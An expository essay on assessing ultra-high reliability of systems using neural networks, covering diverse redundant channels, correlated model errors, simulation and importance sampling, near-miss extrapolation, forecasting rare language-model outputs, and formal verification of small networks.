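Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe how probability models express this idea. Each input has a difficulty θ, the chance that a version produced in a certain way will fail on it. For two channels A and B with average failure probabilities pA and pB, the chance that both fail on a random input is

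pA x pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance term is positive if the inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each channel fails on 1% of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one input in 10,000. On a hard input, both fail with probability 10^-4, even if their programmers have nothing in common. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is 10^-6, which is 100 times the 10^-8 that independence predicts.

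If the channels tend to fail on different inputs, the covariance can be zero or negative. For this reason, nuclear engineers have separate protection channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure.

Knight and Leveson had students write versions of a single small program, and they warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined various coding agents and language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. On one million inputs, the programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which Knight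 and Leveson had thought sound.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. If failures had been independent, the average would have been about 0.3. More than two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures, but a million inputs without a failure only support an upper bound of 3 x 10^-6 on the failure rate per input. If the tester picks the group after seeing the results, the bound is four times as high.

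Redundancy often makes a system more reliable. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus flight controls, which have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where the software was diverse. But an assessor cannot infer from an average benefit how often a particular pair of channels will fail together.

### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Some proposals for redundant neural networks still rely on independence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of two detectors that each find 85% of vehicles, and states that both miss a vehicle 2% of the time. The 2% comes from multiplying 0.15 by 0.15, which is valid only if the misses are independent, so the template asks for test results that demonstrate independence. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests training each network on slightly different data and letting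 the networks vote, on the grounds that such ensembles combine models with independent errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how independent such networks are on small image-classification tasks. They varied the training data, the network design and the starting values. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the networks always fail together.

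For two channels that each fail with probability p, a correlation of ρ means that both fail with probability

p^2 + ρp(1 - p).

With p = 10^-4, this gives:

| Correlation | Chance that both channels fail | Share of the first channel's failures that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2 x 10^-8 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 10^-6 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 10^-5 | 1 in 10 |
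| 0.6 | 6 x 10^-5 | 6 in 10 |

A correlation of just 0.0001 doubles the failure probability. At 0.6, the second network removes less than half of the first one's failures.

For the two vehicle detectors, a correlation of 0.6 would raise the share of vehicles that both miss from 2% to 10%. Testers could detect this correlation with 1,000 vehicles, because they would see about 100 joint misses instead of 22. At failure rates of 10^-4, they would need a far larger test to see any joint misses.

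Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for making the same errors. The penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

Recent studies of language models also report strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

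*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

More accurate models do not seem to fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models give the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, so networks may also share weaknesses unrelated to hard inputs. Training data is an obvious possible source. *Quantifying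 Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found the largest combined risks among models with similar algorithms, the same training data or the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks).

None of these studies measured rare, dangerous failures. A correlation of 0.8 between forecasts cannot be used to calculate precisely how often two pedestrian detectors would fail together if each fails once in 10,000 hours. But the studies leave no reason to presume that separately trained networks fail independently, so a developer who relies on independence has to provide evidence for it.

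### Separate cameras and radar

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has a more promising proposal. Most driverless cars combine data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into one picture of the surroundings. Mobileye instead wants two channels that can each drive the car alone, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. It argues that developers can then validate the two channels separately.

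*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for this design. When software merges all the sensors into one channel, their fields of view overlap but the sensing is not independent. With two complete channels, mud on a camera lens does not affect the radar, and metal plates on the road that cause radar errors do not affect the cameras. The paper counts only sensing failures that could lead to a safety incident, so a car need not detect an object a mile away.

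If the channels failed independently, developers with a target of 10^-8 failures per hour could test each channel to 10^-4 in 30,000 hours, instead of testing the complete car for 3 x 10^8 hours. Using different sensors makes independence more plausible than retraining the same kind of network on the same images does. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, so the channels should fail in different situations.

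But some situations are hard for both channels. Thick fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and neither detects a child behind a parked van. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume independence for isolated environmental problems like glare, but not for software or calibration faults. A software fault can freeze or delay the data from several sensors at once, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy. The paper discusses cars that merge data from their sensors. Fully separate channels would avoid some of these faults, but only if they also had separate clocks, computers and calibration procedures.

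Gottschalk and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale by giving networks different two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation between the networks' failures more than their other methods did, but not enough to achieve the saving in test data that independence would allow. The experiment suggests that different inputs alone do not justify assuming independence. It does not refute Mobileye's argument, because toy digits are a weak substitute for radar and cameras.

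Developers could measure the correlation by running both channels on the same drives, but comparing their outputs would not reveal the failures that matter most. Engineers can investigate a disagreement when only one channel reports a pedestrian, but if both miss the pedestrian, the channels agree and the log shows nothing unusual. Knight and Leveson noted the same flaw in a common proposal to test software by running two versions and accepting any output on which they agree.

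The designers also have to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but acts on the false alarms of both. If each channel raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the car would brake needlessly about once in 5,000 hours, and sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. If the car brakes only when both channels detect an obstacle, it fails to brake when either one misses it.

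### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's answer to the problem of dependence is the strongest: replace one of the two complex channels with one so simple that it may have no dangerous faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, where a software system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

Channel A is the complex one, and it fails on a random demand with probability pA. Channel B is the simple one, and pB is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The probability that both channels fail on a random demand is then at most

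pA x pB.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B handles every demand.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A fails. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

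The third step would not work with two fallible channels, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is hard and that the other may fail too. A channel is perfect only if it handles every demand correctly, so the difficulty of a particular demand has no bearing on whether the channel is perfect.

The product is an average over two possibilities. If pA is 10^-3 and pB is 10^-2, there is a 99% chance that the system never fails and a 1% chance that it fails as often as channel A, on up to one demand in 1,000. The assessor's overall probability of system failure is 10^-5, but no plant would experience that rate in the worst case.

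In practice, assessors do not know pA and pB, and the same doubt may affect both. If the safety requirements are wrong, for example, both channels may do the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something common to both channels makes the system fail. The failure probability is then at most about

C + PA x PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's best estimates. They suggest 10^-5 for C, 10^-3 for PA and 10^-2 for PB, which gives 2 x 10^-5 per demand. With stronger evidence, PA and PB could each be 10^-4 and their product 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5 because of C. British nuclear assessors recommend that nobody claim a lower figure than 10^-5 for common causes.

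Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the result to systems that run continuously. The failure rate per hour is at most channel A's rate multiplied by the probability that channel B is imperfect. For timing failures, in which a computation doesn't finish on time, they consider an imperfection probability between 10^-3 and 10^-4 reasonable, and conclude that a system could achieve fewer than 10^-7 failures per hour. To reach 10^-7 when B's imperfection probability is 10^-3, testing has to show only that channel A's failure rate is at most 10^-4 per hour, which takes 30,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

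This makes the test feasible, but much of the argument then depends on the claim about B. Showing statistically that at most one such channel in 1,000 is imperfect would take 3,000 comparable channels, all of them perfect. Burns and Littlewood instead rely on mathematical analysis, testing and expert judgement, and admit that the estimates are substantially subjective. As a warning, they cite a proof published in 1994 about message timing on the CAN bus, a network that connects electronic units in cars. Manufacturers used the analysis in at least 20 million cars before other researchers found a flaw in it in 2007, although the flaw did not cause missed deadlines.

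An assessor might find it easier to accept that a channel has a tiny probability of failure than that it is perfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, therefore extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second channel.

A neural network can serve as channel A, because the bound doesn't require anyone to understand how it fails. Channel B's perfection has to cover everything it depends on, including its sensors. A simple program that keeps a drone inside a fixed area or shuts down a reactor above a certain temperature could plausibly meet this condition, since engineers can state exactly what it must do. A radar brake that stops for any large object ahead is also simple, but if the radar barely registers some pedestrians, the brake is an imperfect channel for protecting them.

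The rest of the system must also act on channel B's output. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recount that the aircraft had an independent low-fuel monitor. But the warning computer ignored that monitor unless both main fuel computers had failed, and it still classified one of them as healthy.

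## Simulation, accelerated testing and extrapolation from near misses

Redundancy is meant to lower the requirement that each channel has to meet. Developers can also keep the requirement and try to learn more from the tests they can run, by using simulation, concentrating on dangerous situations, or predicting rare failures from more frequent near misses. Each method substitutes an assumption for the hours of testing that developers cannot carry out, so confidence in the result depends on whether anyone can test that assumption.

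### Simulation in bulk

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their original argument after 20 years and found that faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They mention a reactor design proposed for Britain whose protection system must fail on no more than one demand in 10^9. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free demands. If each simulated demand takes 0.1 seconds, 1,000 computers can run them all in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli had already made an exception for protection systems, but simulation also helps with driving. If 10,000 computers each simulate traffic at ten times real speed, they cover the 30 million hours needed for a target of 10^-7 failures per hour in less than two weeks.

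Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the main doubt then moves from the length of the test to the test harness (the software that feeds the system its inputs) and the test oracle. More runs do not reduce this doubt. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a system meets its target, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator would hide the failures of a system that does not. Even after an unlimited number of failure-free runs, the assessor's confidence cannot rise above

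0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 x 0.1) = 91%.

To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce the 10% to about 5%, and that takes evidence about the simulator.

Simulation simplifies the test oracle because the program stores the position of every simulated pedestrian and can detect collisions without human labels. Realistic inputs are harder to produce. If the simulated images lack the glare of a low sun on a wet road, no number of runs will reveal that a detector fails in such glare. Many simulations skip images and give the driving software the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, so they don't test the network that interprets camera images.

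Other road users in a simulation also have to behave realistically. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulation of city traffic that reproduces the real rates, types and severity of crashes, and claims it is the first to do so. The paper also warns that people may drive differently around an autonomous vehicle. Crash records of human drivers cannot show whether the simulation reproduces that difference.

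### Checking a simulator against the road

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical check for simulators in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. Testers run the same kinds of situation on the road and in the simulator, and estimate the probability of failure per situation from each. The simulator passes if, at a chosen confidence level, the two probabilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

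In their invented example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is two percentage points and the confidence is 95%:

| Test | Situations | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 500 | 17 | 3.4% | |
| Simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Simulator, longer run | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

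The testers then run 50,000 situations in the improved simulator and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval describes only the simulator. If the simulator's rate can be off by two percentage points, the real rate could be between about 0.8% and 4.8%. Each new attempt to match the same 500 road situations also makes it more likely that a poor simulator will pass.

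The check becomes much weaker when failures are rare. If the car fails in one situation in a million, 500 road situations will almost certainly contain no failures. A simulator that cannot produce the failure will also show none, so the two results will agree. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a failed check as a good sign that something is wrong, but say that a passed check has to be combined with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it. They leave the method for combining this evidence to future work. They also point out that the simulator and the road can have the same failure rate but quite different failures.

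Testers who rely on bulk simulation assume that the simulator reproduces the real system's rare failures. They can check the simulator against events that happen often on the road, but checking it directly at 10^-7 failures per hour would require the road hours that it was meant to replace.

### Importance sampling

Even in a perfect simulator, plain random testing spends most of its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling means testing rare dangerous situations more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to real frequencies. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws n situations from q and estimates the failure probability as

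(1/n) x the sum of F(x) p(x)/q(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it does not. If the test makes a situation 1,000 times more common than it really is, a failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The saving can be enormous. Let X be a number with a standard normal distribution, such as a measure of how hard the car in front brakes, and suppose the system fails when X is above 6. The probability of this is 9.9 x 10^-10. With plain sampling, estimating a small probability μ to within a relative error (standard deviation) of ε takes about

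n = 1 / (με^2)

draws. As *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates, even a probability of 0.001 needs ten million draws for a 1% error. For X above 6 and a 10% error, n is about 10^11.

Now the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 6 instead of 0. About half the draws are failures, and each gets the weight

p(x)/q(x) = e^(18 - 6x),

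which is 1.5 x 10^-8 at x = 6 and smaller for larger x. The variance of a single weighted draw is 6.9 times the square of the probability being estimated, so a 10% error takes 6.9/0.1^2, or about 700 draws. That is about 150 million times fewer than plain sampling needs.

### Failures in a place where nobody looked

Suppose the system also fails when X is below -5.5, because the network loses track of a car that accelerates away sharply, and nobody suspects this. This second kind of failure has a probability of 1.9 x 10^-8, so the true total failure probability is 2.0 x 10^-8, 20 times the first figure.

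The tester's 700 draws around 6 will not reveal the second kind, because each draw has only about a 7 x 10^-31 chance of falling below -5.5. The tester will report a probability of about 10^-9 with a relative error of about 10%, and will see no sign in the data that this is wrong. In theory the method is still correct on average, because a draw below -5.5 would have a weight of more than 10^22, but no tester will ever see such a draw.

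*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this result for the general case and shows the same problem in practice. The paper tests several methods on a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions. A common method that adapts its sampling distribution as it runs found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated error was mostly below 5%. Another method, multilevel splitting, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

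A tester who knows about both regions can draw half the samples around 6 and half around -5.5, which gives a 10% error with about 1,200 draws. The difficulty is finding out that the second region exists, because plain random sampling would need 160 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting it once. To show at 95% confidence that all unsuspected regions together have a probability below 10^-9, the tester would need, by the rule of three, three billion plain draws without an unexpected failure. Testers with a fast simulator might be able to run that many and so check this assumption within the simulation, but the check takes as many draws as the test they wanted to avoid.

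*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that testers do not always need to find every region, and that doing so may be impractical in complex problems. If the second region began at -7 instead of -5.5, it would add only about 0.1% to the total, so missing it would do no harm. But testers cannot know how likely a region is if they do not know it exists.

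Arief and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that any situation more extreme than one that causes a failure also causes a failure. Under this assumption, a car that avoids a collision when the vehicle in front brakes hard also avoids one when that vehicle brakes gently. Every test without a failure therefore shows that a range of milder situations is safe, and the method calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from the situations not shown to be safe. They tried it on a simulated car following another for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the leading car's acceleration. They report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 10^-8, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

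In that experiment, the car behind used a fixed formula to keep its distance. A trained network may behave less regularly. It might recognize a pedestrian in heavy rain but miss the same pedestrian in light rain, because its errors depend on details of the image as well as on how difficult the conditions are. Testing can disprove the assumption by finding one counterexample, but finding none does not prove it.

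### Simulated traffic that provokes crashes

Importance sampling can lose its advantage when there are many random variables, as there are in real traffic. Suppose the tester in the earlier example also shifts ten other variables by one standard deviation each, and none of them affects the failure. Each unnecessary shift multiplies the variation in the weights by e, so the number of draws rises from 700 to about 17 million. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that importance sampling can become severely inefficient for complex driving situations, and that many methods are therefore limited to short scenes with few moving objects.

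*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem by keeping the surrounding cars in its simulation driving normally most of the time. The cars learn to make hostile manoeuvres only at the moments when these are most useful for the test, so only those moments need reweighting. The paper reports that this greatly reduces the test distance without biasing the result.

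In 2023 Feng and colleagues published a further development, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature*. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the neural networks that choose the manoeuvres learn only from safety-critical data, so the test vehicle meets dangerous events much more often. The team also ran virtual-reality tests with an autonomous vehicle at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. IoT World Today's *Bad Driving Used to Test Driverless Cars* lists running a red light, cutting in and failing to yield at a roundabout among the moments kept for training. It also reports the team's estimate that the method could cut test mileage by 99.9%.

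A reduction of that size would shorten RAND's 275 million miles to 275,000, and its 11 billion to 11 million. Both distances are feasible, especially in simulation. But the reduction applies only to crashes that other road users help cause. If a network sometimes misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and makes the car brake hard on an empty road, testing in more aggressive traffic will not reveal the fault any sooner.

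### Scenario-based testing

Most developers of driverless cars prefer a simpler approach called scenario-based testing. They list potentially dangerous situations, such as a car cutting in, and test many versions of each with different speeds, distances and weather. They can do this in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues argue that the approach lacks a statistical foundation. Developers usually stop when they have covered a chosen share of the possible combinations, but coverage does not show how often the car will fail in use.

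To calculate that, they need the car's failure probability in each kind of situation and how often each kind occurs. If kind i makes up a share s_i of all situations and the car fails in a proportion θ_i of them, the overall probability of failure per situation is

θ = s_1θ_1 + s_2θ_2 + ... + s_nθ_n.

Zhao and colleagues also show that choosing scenarios does not always find faults faster than random driving. Suppose testers divide driving into 100 kinds of situation and can afford 10,000 tests. They can run 100 tests of each kind or draw all 10,000 at random from real driving. The car has one fault, which affects a single kind of situation and causes a failure in one of every 100,000 situations overall:

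| Where the fault is | Chance that random driving misses it | Chance that 100 tests of each kind miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A rare kind (0.1% of driving), in which the car fails 1% of the time | 90% | 37% |
| A common kind (10% of driving), in which the car fails 0.01% of the time | 90% | 99% |

Scenario-based testing works better for rare situations because it tests them more often than real driving would. It is less useful for common situations because most of its tests cover other ones.

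Scenario-based testing can also reduce the time needed to demonstrate a failure rate. Testers can stage the listed situations instead of waiting for them, as with the network added for wet roads and a low sun. But they then leave out the driving between those situations, which they assume is safe. To show that this driving adds no more than 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, they would need to test 30 million hours of it.

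Crash records give the assumption some support for human drivers, because they show which situations people have trouble with. A network can fail in situations that people find easy, so those records are a less reliable guide to what testers can leave out of its tests.

Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, built a test of 118 15-second cases, which takes about half an hour in total. They selected the cases from 55,920 ordinary segments and 90 crashes recorded in a large American study of everyday driving. An algorithm chose the cases to include unusual situations and weighted each case so that together they resemble the full set. The result depends on the weights. In one demonstration, a hypothetical car that failed five low-weight cases came out far safer than a human driver, while one that failed five high-weight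 cases came out nearly 14 times as dangerous.

As a check, Qian and colleagues treated the human drivers in the recordings as the system under test. The method estimated the drivers' crash rate at 1.18 times their actual rate, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The interval includes the correct value of 1, but it is so wide that the test could hardly distinguish a car twice as dangerous as human drivers from one just as safe as they are. The check also uses the same recordings that supplied the cases and the human crash rate, so it does not show that the method can predict the crash rate of a driverless car.

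The 90 crashes came from about 33 million miles of human driving, but the ordinary segments add up to only 233 hours. A situation that people handle easily but a network does not would enter the test only if it appeared in those 233 hours. The 118 cases also rest on the assumption that a car that passes one case would pass all the similar situations that case represents. Testers could check this by running many variations of each case, but at very low failure rates they would again need very many of them.

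### Predicting crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they provide data sooner. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. Testers choose a measure of danger and a threshold, and record by how much each near miss exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is high enough, then under fairly general conditions the probability that a near miss exceeds it by more than y is close to

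(1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ).

The testers fit σ, which sets the scale, and ξ, which describes how quickly the tail falls off. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(-y/σ). When ξ is positive, extreme events are more common than under this exponential, and when ξ is negative, no event can exceed a certain limit.

Suppose a fleet records how many seconds remained to avoid a collision in each encounter, and counts anything under one second as a near miss. A collision is then a near miss that exceeds the threshold by a full second. In 10,000 hours the fleet has 100 near misses, and the fitted σ is 0.1 seconds. The predicted crash rate depends heavily on ξ:

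| ξ | Share of near misses that are collisions | Predicted collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.05 | 9.5 x 10^-7 | 9.5 x 10^-9 |
| 0 | 4.5 x 10^-5 | 4.5 x 10^-7 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 x 10^-4 | 3.0 x 10^-6 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 x 10^-4 | 9.8 x 10^-6 |

The standard error of ξ is about 0.1 with 100 near misses, so the data are compatible with every row of the table. With 10,000 near misses it falls to about 0.01, which makes the prediction much more precise.

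More data do not help with the other assumption, that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that detects every obstacle and sometimes brakes a little late. But if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car does not brake for them at all. If this happens once in a million hours and the car always hits the pedestrian, the near misses recorded in 10,000 hours will probably contain no trace of the problem. Yet this failure alone is more than twice as frequent as the 4.5 x 10^-7 in the middle row.

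Near misses can still reduce the testing needed for this kind of failure. Pedestrians whom the car fails to detect often get out of the way or pass just beside it. If only one such encounter in 20 ends in a collision, testers can demonstrate a collision rate of 10^-7 per hour by showing that the encounters occur less than 2 x 10^-6 times per hour. That takes 1.5 million hours without an encounter, instead of 30 million hours without a collision. But the testers have to notice every encounter, and they need evidence that only one in 20 ends in a collision.

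A predicted crash rate can be checked against observed crashes only where crashes are frequent enough to count. A method that predicts human crash rates well at a busy junction may still be wrong about a network that fails once in ten million hours. Checking its prediction for the network would require the long test that the method was meant to replace.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

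Researchers can check extrapolation more easily with language models, because they can generate very many outputs and count the failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of queries to predict how a model would respond to a much larger set. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models.

Language models have an equivalent of a near miss. A model usually chooses its words at random according to probabilities that researchers can calculate, so they can measure how likely a harmful answer was even when the model refused. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. They convert each probability p into a score, -ln(-ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend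 the line to rarer queries, which assumes that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail.

They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries they made forecasts for much larger sets, and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

| Quantity forecast | Average error with the Gumbel method | Average error with the bell curve |
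|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, the Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. This accuracy could help a developer decide whether a problem needs attention before release. But it would be too low to show that a system meets a safety target, since a 50-fold error is larger than the difference between two integrity levels.

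Jones and colleagues tested their assumption about the tail over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect it to hold for much larger deployments but did not generate the millions or billions of queries needed to check. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source, whereas people who want harmful answers change their questions when the first ones fail.

Other researchers have tried to estimate much smaller probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, explains that importance sampling is likely to fail if the search finds no input that triggers the rare output. It proposes fitting a probability distribution to the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and using it to calculate how often the output should occur. One version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with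 every second part, so that 10,000 recorded activations yield 100 million artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, as an engineer might assume of two redundant channels.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared these methods on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated the probability that a model would choose a particular word fragment as its next output, for probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero. The method that recombines activations generally overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

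Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If there are nine levels, and a tenth of the activations that reach each level pass it, the overall probability is 10^-9, but each step needs only a modest sample. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low. They traced the low estimates to a poor match between the real activations and the distribution they had assumed.

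They could find these errors because Wu and Hilton had already measured the probabilities by running the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An output with a probability of 10^-9 occurs about four times in that many runs, so even these measurements are rough for the rarest outputs. Checking the methods at this level took more runs than the three billion that the rule of three requires to demonstrate a failure probability of 10^-9 directly.

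## What remains when a high-integrity target cannot be tested

A developer who cannot test a neural network against a target between 10^-7 and 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour can look for other kinds of evidence, use the network for a less critical function, or seek approval on other grounds. The developer can also admit that the evidence supports only a weaker claim.

### Proving properties of a small network

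Neural network verification uses a computer to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. Most networks consist largely of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 2 and two such units:

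- h1 = max(0, x - 1)
- h2 = max(0, 1 - x)

The output is y = h1 + h2, and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so this method bounds y only between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is below 1, h1 is zero and y = 1 - x, which is at most 1. If x is 1 or more, h2 is zero and y = x - 1, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

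A network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 cases, about 2 x 10^90. Verifiers can skip most of them, because many units stay in one state throughout a small input range. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

They tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original version looks up advice in about two gigabytes of tables, and researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace them. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for turning left or right, weakly or strongly, and for doing nothing.

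One property requires the network to advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. "Near" means 250 to 400 feet away, and the other four inputs also have exact ranges. Katz and colleagues proved this property for one of the networks. For another property, their program found an encounter in which the network gave advice that the property ruled out. Some proofs took hours and a few did not finish. Verification tools have since become much faster. An annual competition gives each tool about two minutes for each of 186 problems about these networks, and by 2023 the best tools solved nearly all of them.

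Verification can also cover inputs that fall between the entries of a lookup table. For each cell of the table, a program can try to prove that the network only gives advice that the table lists for at least one of the cell's corners. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed using the network only where it had passed such a check and keeping the original table for the rest. This design could support a very strict target for the network, because the evidence that it is correct no longer depends on a sample of inputs.

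The proof covers only one piece of advice at a time. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on the sequence of advice, how the aircraft respond and whether the sensors measure the distance correctly.

### Why nobody can prove that a network recognizes every pedestrian

To verify a pedestrian detector in the same way, someone would have to define which images contain a pedestrian as a condition on the brightness of each pixel. Nobody can do this, which is why developers train a network on examples instead.

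Researchers therefore usually verify a narrower property of image networks, called local robustness. They take a labelled image and prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Tools can do this for some networks with millions of adjustable numbers. But these proofs, like tests on slightly altered copies of an image, provide no direct evidence about new scenes.

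Some useful properties of a driving network have exact definitions. A developer might prove that the braking command never weakens when the measured distance to an obstacle shrinks and everything else stays the same. Such a proof rules out one kind of dangerous behaviour but does not help if the network that measures the distance has missed the obstacle.

Even a completed proof leaves some doubt, because the verification program may have a fault or the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently than the proof assumes. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a proof is valid, and thinks that if it is invalid, the component might fail once in 10^5 hours. The expected failure rate is then 0.01 x 10^-5, or 10^-7 per hour, which is a hundred times the limit for catastrophic conditions. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turns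 out to be false, and without such data the assessor has to rely on judgement for the 99% figure.

The property being proved may also be wrong. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software deployed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust only once both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, and on that landing they deployed too late. The software met its requirements, so a proof against those requirements would have succeeded.

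### Giving the network less to do

If nobody can show that a network meets a strict target, designers can arrange the system so that the network doesn't have to meet it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study for the US government, recommends limiting a system's functions and complexity when developers cannot produce the evidence at a reasonable cost. It adds that some systems may be impossible to build to the required standard with current technology.

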